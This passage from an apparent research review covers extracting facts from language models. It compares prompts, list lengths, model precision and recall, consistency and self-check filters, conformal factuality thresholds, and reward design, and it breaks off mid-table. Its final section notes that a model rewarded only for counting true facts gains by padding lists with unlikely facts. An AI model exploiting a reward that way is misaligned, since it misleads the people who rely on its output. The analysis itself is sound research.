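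Merging duplicates can make an error harder to notice. If the crawl treats all five names for the Elbe as one river, it queries the model about the river once and gets one length. The contradiction between 1,094 and 1,091 km disappears, although nobody has checked which figure is right.

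## Controlling how many facts a prompt asks for

Besides merging duplicates after a model has written a list, researchers can also try to control the list beforehand by stating in the prompt how many facts to give. Hu and colleagues did this for GPTKB to vary the length of the lists. Their prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and the model has to estimate each subject's popularity.

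### Lists of ten and lists of fifty

GPT-4o-mini seems to have copied the numbers in the prompt instead of basing the length of each list on how much it could recall. It stated facts about 2.9 million entities. It gave 10 triples for 860,000 of them and 50 for 66,000, and most of the other lists were close to one of these lengths. The amount a model can recall should vary smoothly across millions of people, films and villages, so it is unlikely to cluster around the two numbers in the prompt.

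The model may also have treated too many subjects as popular. The average entity in GPTKB has 35 triples. If every list had either 10 or 50 triples, 62.5% of the entities would have to have the longer list for the average to be 35, but only 37% of the entities are in Wikidata. A few extremely long lists could also have raised the average.

A long list can cover few kinds of fact. The prompt asks for a separate triple for each object, so a model can reach a high number by adding objects to a single relation. For example, GPTKB's entry for Vienna has 58 statements and is dominated by the relation "famousFor", with objects such as Sigmund Freud and the Vienna Coffee Festival.

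GPT-4o-mini returned nothing for about half of the 5.8 million names, as the prompt allowed. Hu and colleagues did not run the crawl without that instruction, so its effect is unknown. The instruction can help only if the model can detect when it lacks facts about a name. Llama 4 Scout was also allowed to return nothing, but it still wrote about most of BeQu's made-up names.

### Twenty models with the same prompt

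Giordano and Razniewski gave the GPTKB prompt to all 20 models in BeQu. The table shows seven of them, ordered by how much they wrote.

| Model | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 88.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 24.6% |
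| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 34.9% |

None of the 20 models had both high precision and high recall, and none had a recall above 35%. Giordano and Razniewski describe this as a frontier along which models gain on one measure by losing some of the other. The strongest models fit that description, but many others are worse on both measures than a model on the frontier. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, could improve a great deal on both without reaching the frontier.

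Giordano and Razniewski conclude that models are limited mainly by what they fail to state. But the 35% exaggerates the shortfall because the reference triples are noisy. If only the 64.1% of them that passed BeQu's own precision check are worth stating, a very good answer would have a recall of about 64%.

The reference collection also seems repetitive. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated about 13 triples per entity but got credit for about 28 of the roughly 110 reference triples, or a quarter. One stated fact must therefore often match several reference triples, presumably because many web pages repeat the same basics. Once a model has stated those basics, further true facts raise its recall only slowly.

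### Changing the suggested numbers

Hu and colleagues proposed more conservative prompts to improve precision. Giordano and Razniewski tested this by changing only the numbers in the prompt, with reasoning switched off. The first column of the table below gives the suggested number of facts for popular subjects, then for less popular ones. The fifth row has the original GPTKB numbers.

| Suggested facts | GPT-5.4 triples | Precision | Recall | DeepSeek V3.2 triples | Precision | Recall |
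|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 / 1 | 11 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 11 | 68.6% | 19.6% |
| 10–20 / 1–2 | 13 | 80.1% | 20.5% | 16 | 63.8% | 20.9% |
| 25–50 / 3–5 | 19 | 73.4% | 24.5% | 28 | 54.6% | 25.7% |
| 33–66 / 3–7 | 24 | 72.0% | 27.9% | 38 | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| 50–100 / 5–10 | 24 | 71.0% | 25.9% | 36 | 54.4% | 26.7% |
| 75–150 / 8–15 | 33 | 71.5% | 26.5% | 51 | 50.3% | 26.6% |
| 100–200 / 10–20 | 26 | 71.5% | 27.4% | 56 | 49.4% | 27.2% |

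These models did not follow the suggested numbers as closely as GPT-4o-mini seems to have. The numbers rose about twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the average length of GPT-5.4's lists little more than doubled and that of DeepSeek V3.2's grew fivefold. With the smallest numbers, both models averaged 11 triples, more than the prompt suggested even for popular subjects. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 4 and 8 triples regardless of the numbers in the prompt.

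The suggested upper number did affect GPT-5.4's longest lists. The longest had 58 triples when the prompt suggested up to 50, 68 for up to 66, 97 for up to 100 and 170 for up to 200. The suggestion therefore acted partly as a limit for the subjects on which GPT-5.4 produced the most triples, but something else determined the length of the lists for typical subjects.

Recall stopped rising at 33–66 requested facts for both models, but asking for more sometimes made the lists longer. Multiplying list length by precision gives a rough estimate of marginal precision, the share of added triples that were supported. Between the smallest requests and 33–66, it was about 67% for GPT-5.4 and 49% for DeepSeek V3.2. Going from 33–66 to 100–200 added another 18 triples per entity for DeepSeek V3.2, but only about 37% of those were supported, and recall did not improve.

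The 33–66 range gave both models their best F1, but it may not really be better than the original range. GPT-5.4 scored 0.402 with it and 0.380 with the original range. In BeQu's main experiment, GPT-5.4's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.012 over five identical runs, so a gap of 0.022 could easily be due to chance.

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that prompts can steer precision and recall only to a limited extent. That describes GPT-5.4 well, but it understates the effect on DeepSeek V3.2, whose precision fell by 19 points between the smallest and largest numbers of facts requested.

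### Restricting the kinds of fact

A schema is a fixed vocabulary for relations, such as Wikidata's or the Schema.org vocabulary that websites use to label their content. Giordano and Razniewski tried each schema with two prompts, one that only named the schema and one that also listed the relations the model could use. They also tested LMCRAWL's two-step approach, which asks about one relation at a time. Reasoning was again off. The table gives the Schema.org results, and its first row repeats the figures for the original GPTKB prompt.

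| Prompt | GPT-5.4 triples | Precision | Recall | DeepSeek V3.2 triples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | 24 | 71.0% | 25.9% | 36 | 54.4% | 26.7% |
| Schema.org named | 22 | 70.9% | 22.2% | 64 | 57.8% | 22.8% |
| Schema.org with a list | 8 | 83.9% | 11.7% | 15 | 75.0% | 12.6% |
| One relation at a time | 31 | 51.7% | 20.7% | 172 | 39.2% | 25.0% |

Naming Schema.org hardly changed precision. Listing the permitted relations raised precision by 13 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for DeepSeek V3.2, but roughly halved their recall. The lists contained popular, general properties, so the models had fewer chances to state obscure details. GPT-5.4 took 98–99% of its relation names from the permitted list, but DeepSeek V3.2 took only 59% from the Schema.org list.

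Asking for fewer facts shortens an answer but loses less recall than using a fixed list. With the smallest suggested numbers, GPT-5.4 gave 11 triples per entity and had a recall of 20.7%, compared with 8 triples and 11.7% under the Schema.org list. Under the rule that subtracts a fixed penalty for each false entry, the Schema.org list scores higher only if the penalty for an unsupported triple is about twice the credit for a supported one. A fixed list also reintroduces availability bias, since the model can return hobbies, for example, only if somebody thought to put them on the list.

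Asking about one relation at a time lowered both measures for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. A likely reason is that the first step lists relations that apply to an entity, whether or not the model can recall the facts themselves. For example, a model can correctly list "spouse" as a relation for a politician without being able to recall the spouse's name, which the next prompt then asks for. It may answer "don't know", but earlier tests suggest that models don't do so often enough. In an open list, the model can leave the spouse out.

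Llama 4 Scout was the exception. Asking about one relation at a time doubled its recall from about 6% to 13%, while its precision fell from 51.7% to 43.9%. Its short answers to the open request had evidently left out facts it could state. Asking by relation also produced a few runaway answers, one of which listed 6,419 triples for a single subject.

Giordano and Razniewski don't mention the rewording step that Cohen and colleagues used to filter the objects, so their results may not be a fair test of the full method. Splitting a request by topic made GPT-4o's biographies slightly more precise. This method falls between the two approaches because the model still chooses the facts within each topic.

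### More reasoning

Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high increased its recall by 13 points and reduced its precision by 8 points. At low effort, it produced a reasoning trace for only 60 of the 500 entities.

Opus left fewer entities blank at high effort, but this explains only a small part of the gain in recall. At low effort, it answered 410 of the 500 entities, so its overall recall of 17.2% means about 21% on those it answered. If it had answered 485 entities, as it did at high effort, with the same 21% recall, its overall recall would have been about 20%. The other 10 points of the gain came from longer lists.

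More reasoning effort made little difference to the other two models in the experiment. GPT-5.4's recall was 24.4% at low effort, 26.5% at medium and 26.0% at high, and its precision stayed between 83.5% and 85.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 23.5%, 26.2% and 24.5% at the same settings, and its precision was 92.2% at low effort and about 88% at medium and high. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that reasoning effort has little effect on most models.

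That conclusion comes from comparing different amounts of reasoning. For GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on at all seems to matter much more than adjusting the amount. With the original GPTKB prompt, its precision was 71.0% in the experiment without reasoning and 83.5% at low effort, while its recall was about the same (25.9% and 24.4%). None of the changes to the suggested numbers raised its precision as much with so little loss of recall. Giordano and Razniewski warn against comparing scores across these experiments because the reasoning setting differs, but the effect of that setting is what matters here, and the entities, prompt and judge were the same.

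GPT-5.4 also left more names blank when it reasoned, stating facts about roughly 450 subjects, compared with about 500 without reasoning. Even if everything it wrote about the extra 50 was unsupported, leaving them out would raise precision only from 71% to 79%, so reasoning must also have improved the remaining lists.

### Facts that a model has but leaves out

GPT-5.4's recall never exceeded 28%, even when the prompt suggested larger numbers of facts. A lack of stored facts is unlikely to be the main reason, since all BeQu entities have substantial Wikipedia articles and Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested. The best of those models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

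Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. They collected right and wrong answers to a question, gave each answer a score, and defined the model's knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability of generating the answer. The internal score comes from a simple classifier trained to predict from the network's internal vectors whether an answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if $K$ is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external score.

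One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. The comparison included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability ordered three pairs correctly, so $K$ was 0.375. The internal score ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so $K$ was 1. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

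Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external one. The increase was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

These results help explain why asking for more facts doesn't get a model to state everything it has stored. If a fact doesn't come up in 1,000 attempts at a direct question, asking for 200 facts instead of 100 probably won't produce it. However, picking a right answer out of a set is easier than recalling it, and all three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

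Whether a model produces a fact also depends on the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, at 105 training checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B. The tests used six formats, including sentence completion, question answering and multiple choice. If the model kept one copy of each fact for every purpose, a fact it could supply in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered.

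In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the fact was not available by the expected checkpoint. The figure was similar for a model with 32 billion parameters, at 50.3%. Some of these facts may have become available later, so the figures don't mean that half the facts stayed confined to one format. Facts carried over to other formats better if they first appeared in one where the model had to produce the answer itself, and often didn't carry over if they first appeared in multiple-choice questions.

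Elhelo and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that are used to recall one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, they switched off the parts they had found for a country's official language in a given format. Accuracy on that fact fell by 29% to 89% in that format and by no more than 8% in the others. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to use several of these sets of parts, which may be one way it helps recall.

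They did not test lists of triples. If lists behave like other formats, a list will omit some facts that the same model could give when asked directly. Llama 4 Scout improved when asked for one relation at a time, which fits this explanation, but GPT-5.4's recall fell, which does not. That test is imperfect because the model chose the relations itself, so it was never asked about any relation missing from its first answer.

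Related facts can also help a model recall another fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues extracted facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Even a meaningless trace that repeated "Let me think." raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions.

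An open list may help in a similar way, since the model has already written several facts about the subject before it reaches the next one. This could be why extra reasoning effort added so little recall for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although nobody has tested this. The models may also be reasoning in a way that doesn't help recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not, by default, reason as well as they could for recall, based on tests with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step.

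### Asking for a count first

A researcher could ask the model how many facts it knows about an entity and then request that many, instead of suggesting a number. This would work only if the model could gauge its own knowledge to some degree. ChatGPT failed to say how many people it knew, which is discouraging, but counting the facts it knows about one entity is a much smaller task.

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* They trained small models on the diaries of invented people, who had each written one to eight entries. They then asked the models for all of one person's entries in order, and counted an answer as right only if it had the correct number of entries and no mistakes.

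The smallest models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones usually stopped after the right number. With 32,000 diarists, Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT model got 92% of the answers entirely right. Diarists with eight entries were no harder than those with one. All the models did better when each diarist's entries were in a single training document, but facts about real people are rarely grouped that way.

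The evidence supports a narrower claim than Prato and colleagues' conclusion that large enough models know how much they know, because the training data included the same kind of question about 90% of the diarists, with the right answers. The entries were also numbered, and when the researchers supplied the first and third, the models went on to the fourth. This suggests that the models were following a sequence and had learned where it ended, but facts about a footballer have no such order.

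The experiment also never asked the model for a count in advance. A model would generate that count like any other text, so it might well be a round number such as 10 or 50. Researchers could easily check this by comparing the counts for a few hundred entities with the number of supported facts in the lists that follow.

### Choosing a range for two entities

The right length depends on how quickly marginal precision falls and how much harm a false fact does. The precision figures in this example are invented, because BeQu did not vary the suggested numbers separately for popular and obscure entities. They describe a model that can recall a lot about Vienna and very little about a minor footballer. The last two columns give one point for each true fact and subtract either one or three points for each false one.

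| Facts in the list | Share true | Points with a penalty of 1 | Points with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1 to 10 | 95% | +9.0 | +8.0 |
| Vienna, 11 to 25 | 88% | +11.4 | +7.8 |
| Vienna, 26 to 50 | 78% | +14.0 | +3.0 |
| Vienna, 51 to 100 | 60% | +10.0 | −30.0 |
| Footballer, 1 to 3 | 90% | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Footballer, 4 and 5 | 60% | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Footballer, 6 to 10 | 30% | −2.0 | −9.0 |

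With a penalty of 1, the best choices are 100 facts about Vienna and 5 about the footballer. With a penalty of 3, they are 50 and 3, so GPTKB's suggestion of "5 or 10" for less popular subjects would be too high. Ten facts about the footballer would then score −8.4, worse than an empty list. A researcher who wanted the highest F1 would probably keep all ten, since a 30% chance of being right is above 0.2, half of GPT-5.4's F1 of about 0.4.

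Writing these numbers into the prompt would not be enough, because GPT-5.4 averaged 11 triples even when the prompt suggested a single fact for less popular subjects. A researcher would need to try several suggested numbers on a sample of entities and check, separately for popular and obscure ones, how many facts come back and how many of the added facts are true. It would also be safer to set each entity's range from an outside measure of popularity than from the model's judgment. In a crawl, this is possible for only some names, since many are not in Wikidata. Using the lower range for the rest would be cautious, but it would shorten the lists for well-known things that Wikidata has under another name.

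## Checking and filtering facts after they are generated

Asking for a longer list produces more true facts as well as more false ones. When the BeQu prompt suggested the longest lists, DeepSeek V3.2 added 18 triples per entity, and about 37% of them were supported. A researcher can therefore ask for a long list and discard the unsupported triples afterwards. A perfect filter would keep about seven of the 18.

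Filters give each fact a score and discard those below a threshold. The score can come from comparing repeated answers, asking the model about each fact separately, the model's confidence, or searching for supporting documents. A filter can't add facts, so it can only lower the list's recall.

### Forty candidates and two thresholds

In a hypothetical example, a model lists 40 facts about a minor composer, and 26 of them are true. A researcher samples five more answers and scores each fact by how many of those answers contain it.

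| Samples that contain the fact | Facts | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The next table compares keeping every fact with filtering at two possible thresholds. The last two columns show scores that add one point for each true fact and subtract either one or nine points for each false one.

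| Facts kept | Number | Precision | True facts lost | Points with a penalty of 1 | Points with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 65% | 0 | +12 | −100 |
| Score of 3 or more | 26 | 85% | 4 | +18 | −14 |
| Score of 5 | 12 | 92% | 15 | +10 | +2 |

The lower threshold removes 10 false facts and 4 true ones. Moving to the higher threshold removes 3 more false facts but 11 more true ones, which is worthwhile only if false facts are very harmful. One false fact appears in all five samples, so no threshold on this score can remove it without removing every fact.

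### Agreement between runs

Giordano and Razniewski tried this kind of filter on their repeated crawls about Babylon. They kept only the entities that three crawls had in common, did the same for two other groups of three crawls, and compared the three filtered sets. On average, 75% of the entities in one filtered set had a close semantic match in another, compared with 58.3% for single crawls. But the filtered sets had only 564 to 689 entities, while an average crawl had 1,670, so the filter discarded about 60% of them.

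A vote keeps triples that appear in a minimum number of crawls, which is less strict than requiring every crawl to agree. Over ten crawls, 20,859 of the 53,320 different triples appeared at least twice, 12,738 at least three times and 6,532 at least five times. Giordano and Razniewski published the version that requires at least three crawls, because the curve of triples remaining at each minimum bends most sharply there. Its size is close to the single-crawl average of 11,671 triples. Giordano and Razniewski did not measure accuracy, and the bend is no reason to expect accuracy to be best at three, because it depends only on how many triples remain.

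The vote also discards facts for reasons unrelated to truth. It counts only triples with identical wording, so a fact that the model phrases differently each time can be discarded. It would also discard all seven triples about the Celestial Bull, because only two crawls reached it, but keep ten triples about the goddess Ereshkigal that were identical in seven crawls. Repeating the request for each entity within one crawl would avoid the second problem, because every entity would get the same number of answers.

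Small crawls are cheap to repeat. All the OpenAI calls for Giordano and Razniewski's study cost about $80, including trial runs. But a single run of GPTKB v1.5 cost $14,136, so ten would cost about $141,000.

For long answers in prose, the filter has to recognize the same fact in different words. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 write a biography, split it into claims, and sample five alternative biographies at temperature 1. GPT-4 then counted how many of the alternatives contained each claim. Only 25% to 30% of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering by this count raised the share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The test covered only 50 people, and unverifiable claims were treated as false.

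Sampling adds time as well as cost. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), scoring a biography by comparing samples took 3.25 seconds, while having a model rate the claims directly took 1.2 seconds. A variant that builds knowledge graphs for the comparison took 19.3 seconds.

### Asking about each fact separately

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model check its own answer. Parović, Li and Du (2025), in *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, applied it to knowledge bases about books and landmarks. Their crawl repeatedly asks for ten more entries of some kind, such as ten more books by an author, even if the author wrote only two. They added the check to this step because it produced the most hallucinations:

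1. The model lists the ten titles.
2. It writes templates for checking questions, based on an example.
3. It uses the templates to write one or two questions about each title.
4. It answers each question separately, so that one answer can't influence the next.
5. It receives the original list with the questions and answers, and writes a corrected list.

Parović and colleagues ran the crawl with and without the check, and looked up the resulting entities in Wikidata. The last column below shows an estimate of how many of the extra entities in the unchecked crawl were in Wikidata, calculated the same way as marginal precision.

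| Model and topic | Entities with the check | In Wikidata | Entities without it | In Wikidata | Extra entities in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, books | 26,466 | 52.4% | 53,049 | 42.5% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, books | 33,589 | 41.1% | 87,050 | 28.1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, landmarks | 22,225 | 43.2% | 45,916 | 37.1% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, landmarks | 65,090 | 30.9% | 99,947 | 27.4% | 21% |

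The check raised the share of entities found in Wikidata by 3.5 to 13 percentage points and reduced the number of entities by 35% to 61%. The model didn't necessarily reject all the entities that were lost, because when it removed a title, the crawl also lost whatever it would have reached from that title.

The Wikidata figures understate precision with and without the check. Parović and colleagues examined 180 relations that had not been matched to Wikidata, all from the checked Llama crawl about books, and found that 103 were correct. Most of the correct ones were in Wikidata under a different wording, such as "Pulitzer Prize" for "Pulitzer Prize for Fiction", and the rest were missing from it.

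The check was also by far the slowest part of the crawl. A request for ten more entries took about 2.5 seconds with Llama, and checking the reply took about 40.

Self-checking becomes harder to justify as the original list gets more accurate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that if 10% of the candidates are wrong, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful checker has to do better. This amounts to giving false facts a penalty of 1, because the checker must remove more false facts than true ones. With a penalty of 9, it could remove up to nine true facts for each false one and do no worse than accepting everything.

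### Errors that every sample repeats

The main objection to both methods is that a model may repeat the same mistake in every sample and confirm it when asked. Tan and colleagues, who counted errors that stayed the same in 15 samples, also tested whether common methods could detect these errors. They measured the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

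A method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that stayed the same. The low scores follow almost directly from how these errors were selected, since repeated errors produce no disagreement to detect. They still show that agreement alone doesn't protect against repeated errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) similarly found that confidently repeated errors were harder to detect, both by comparing runs and by using a signal within a single run, and that the difficulty varied by model.

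Asking the model a separate question about its answer can expose an error that repeating the original question does not. Tan and colleagues showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true. The probability it gave to "True" scored 0.53 to 0.75 on the stable errors, which was better than chance in every test and better than agreement in all but one. However, asking separately also worked less well on stable errors than on varying ones. The earlier experiments in which ChatGPT recognized most of its own false justifications in a new session also support using a separate question.

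Checking a fact with a separate question should help most if the surrounding text caused the error, for instance because the prompt required ten titles. It should help less if the model learned a wrong fact in training, since it would probably give the same wrong answer again. Sampling at a higher temperature may expose some of these errors, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong founding date for Kreeda Bharti.

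A second model can also help find stable errors. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on a second model's internal vectors as it read the first model's answer, and combined its score with that of a classifier trained on the first model. On stable errors from a dataset that the classifiers hadn't trained on, this raised detection scores from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

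Some of that gain may come from using a better model. In one comparison, the classifier for the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers scored 0.825, the one for Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and the two combined scored 0.879. The method also needs labelled answers and access to the models' internal vectors, which makers of commercial models usually don't provide. Comparing two models' answers is simpler, but disagreement about an obscure person may only mean that the second model doesn't know the fact.

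### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

In the example of the composer, the researcher could choose a threshold because the table showed which facts were true. For a new subject, nobody knows this in advance. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from labelled examples and guarantees how often the result will be acceptable. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to long answers:

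1. Collect answers to $n$ prompts, split them into claims, score every claim, and have people label each claim as true or false.
2. For each answer $i$, find $r_i$, the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. This is just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
3. Choose the tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the values $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and let $\hat q$ be the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding up.
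4. For every new answer, delete the claims that score below $\hat q$.

The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{no false claim remains}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 50 labelled answers and an $\alpha$ of 20%, the threshold is the 41st smallest value. If the new answer comes from the same population as the labelled ones, its $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions in the combined order. The probability that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore 41/51, or 80.4%. The proof holds even if the scores are poor, but the method then deletes more claims to meet the target.

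Here, 80% factuality means that four answers in five contain no false claims. The figure isn't comparable with precision, because a list with one error among 40 facts fails just as a list of 40 errors does. An empty answer counts as a success, so a filter that emptied 60% of the answers would still meet an 80% target if half of the rest contained an error. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that guarantees a minimum share of true claims in each answer, which is closer to what a knowledge base needs, but they found that it allowed only small gains.

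The guarantee also requires the labelled answers and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A crawl would violate this if the labelled answers were about well-known people and the new ones came from its tenth layer. Noh and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by setting thresholds on easier medical questions and applying them to harder ones. With a target of 80%, only 65% to 77% of the answers were free of false claims, depending on the group of questions.

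Even without a mismatch, the guarantee holds only on average across possible sets of labelled answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly drew different sets of 25, the share of answers without errors had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

### Why an average guarantee can fail for obscure subjects

Suppose 10% of the people in a dataset are obscure. If 95% of the answers about everyone else are error-free, but only 45% of the answers about obscure people are, then 90% of all answers are still error-free. The 90% guarantee holds overall, but it misleads a reader who looks up an obscure person.

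Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered claims from biographies of 8,516 people written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they used a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied between groups of people with different numbers of Wikipedia page views. Letting the threshold depend on page views brought each group's error rate close to the target. This meant keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

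In a similar test with a target of 80%, Noh and colleagues report that with a single threshold, 74% of the answers about the least-viewed people were free of false claims, compared with 85% for the most-viewed. Topic also matters. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found that a single threshold was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. They corrected this by predicting the threshold from the content of the prompt.

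A filter can meet these targets and still delete nearly every claim. The table shows the share of claims that remained after filtering in Noh and colleagues' test on biographies.

| Target share of answers without a false claim | One threshold for everyone | Threshold that depends on the prompt | Separate thresholds for groups, with three models scoring the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
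| 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

The 2% is far below Mohri and Hashimoto's result of about half. They used GPT-4 and checked claims with Google. Noh and colleagues drew on Cherian and colleagues' biographies, which were written by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and labeled automatically using Wikipedia. Both differences probably reduce the number of answers in which the highest-scoring claims all count as true.

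The results in the last column come partly from a different way of choosing claims. In the original method, the highest-scoring false claim alone determines $r_i$. Noh and colleagues instead sort the claims by their estimated probability of being true and multiply the probabilities, starting from the highest. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.82, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps three claims. If the probabilities were correct and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that every kept claim is true. Neither condition holds exactly, and calibration on labelled answers corrects for this.

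The probabilities are a weighted average of ratings from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Better scores help by separating true claims from false ones more clearly. Cherian and colleagues similarly learned to combine four scores for medical answers, which raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a target of 90%.

Scores based only on the model's own token probabilities are still weak at picking out false claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six of them on three open models, using a measure on which perfect detection would get 1. Random guessing got between 0.14 and 0.19, and the best of the six got between 0.24 and 0.37.

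Another option is to keep most of the answer and state a lower probability that it is free of errors. In Cherian and colleagues' example about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay. Their method sets the probability for each prompt so that at least 70% of the claims are kept. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies fairly well. For biographies, Cherian and colleagues also allowed up to three false claims, because their scores were less reliable there.

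For a crawl, someone would have to label enough answers about obscure entities to set a separate threshold for them. These experiments grouped entities by Wikipedia page views, but many entities in a crawl have no Wikipedia page, and their facts are also the hardest to label.

### Checking against documents

Searching for documents can catch errors that the model repeats in every answer, because the evidence comes from outside the model. The program checks each fact much as the audits of GPTKB did, but deletes unsupported facts instead of only counting them.

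Suppose a list has 80 true facts and 20 false ones, and the filter does as well as BeQu's precision check, which accepted 91.5% of triples from Wikipedia and 2.2% of those with a swapped object. The filter would keep about 73 true facts and less than one false one, so precision would rise from 80% to about 99%, but about seven true facts would be lost. A real filter would do worse, because a model's own errors are harder to catch than swapped objects. The lost facts would probably be mainly about obscure subjects, for which the search finds fewer documents.

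A search can also confirm facts that are irrelevant or trivial. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that common scoring methods give credit for any claim with supporting evidence, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for models that gave long answers. Triples are less likely to be irrelevant because each one must be about the subject, but a model could still pad a list with trivial facts that pass every check.

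The first GPTKB crawl produced about 17 triples per request, so searching for evidence on each triple separately would take about 17 searches for every original request. Collecting documents once per entity, as BeQu does, would need only 2.9 million collections, but the judge would still have to read passages for each triple.

Some researchers combine retrieval with conformal thresholds. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a threshold to claims after several rounds of search, and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) does so after a model has decided what to search for. In the second paper's experiments, fewer answers kept any claims under stricter targets, but a larger share of those answers were fully supported. In both papers the model can use retrieved documents as it writes, so the results don't show how well the method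 would filter facts recalled from memory.

Filtering against documents suits people who want reliable facts, but it also removes the model's false beliefs and true facts that no website records, which a researcher studying the model's beliefs would want to keep. Storing the result of the check with each triple, instead of deleting the triples that fail, would serve both uses.

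## Training models to state more facts without inventing more

Developers can change the model itself instead of filtering its lists afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. How much the trained model writes depends largely on what the reward counts.

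### Rewarding only precision, or only detail

Suppose a model can state four facts about a village, with chances of 98%, 90%, 75% and 50% of being true. Its expected precision is 98% if it states only the first, 94% with two facts, 88% with three and 78% with all four. A model rewarded only for precision therefore does best by stating a single fact. If the reward is instead the number of true facts, the model does best by stating all four, and would gain from adding a fifth with a 1% chance of being true, since false facts don't reduce the reward.

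Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with different rewards and kept everything else the same. One reward gave a point if the answer had no unsupported sentence. Another measured how much of a checklist for that question the answer covered, without checking whether it was true. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
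|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
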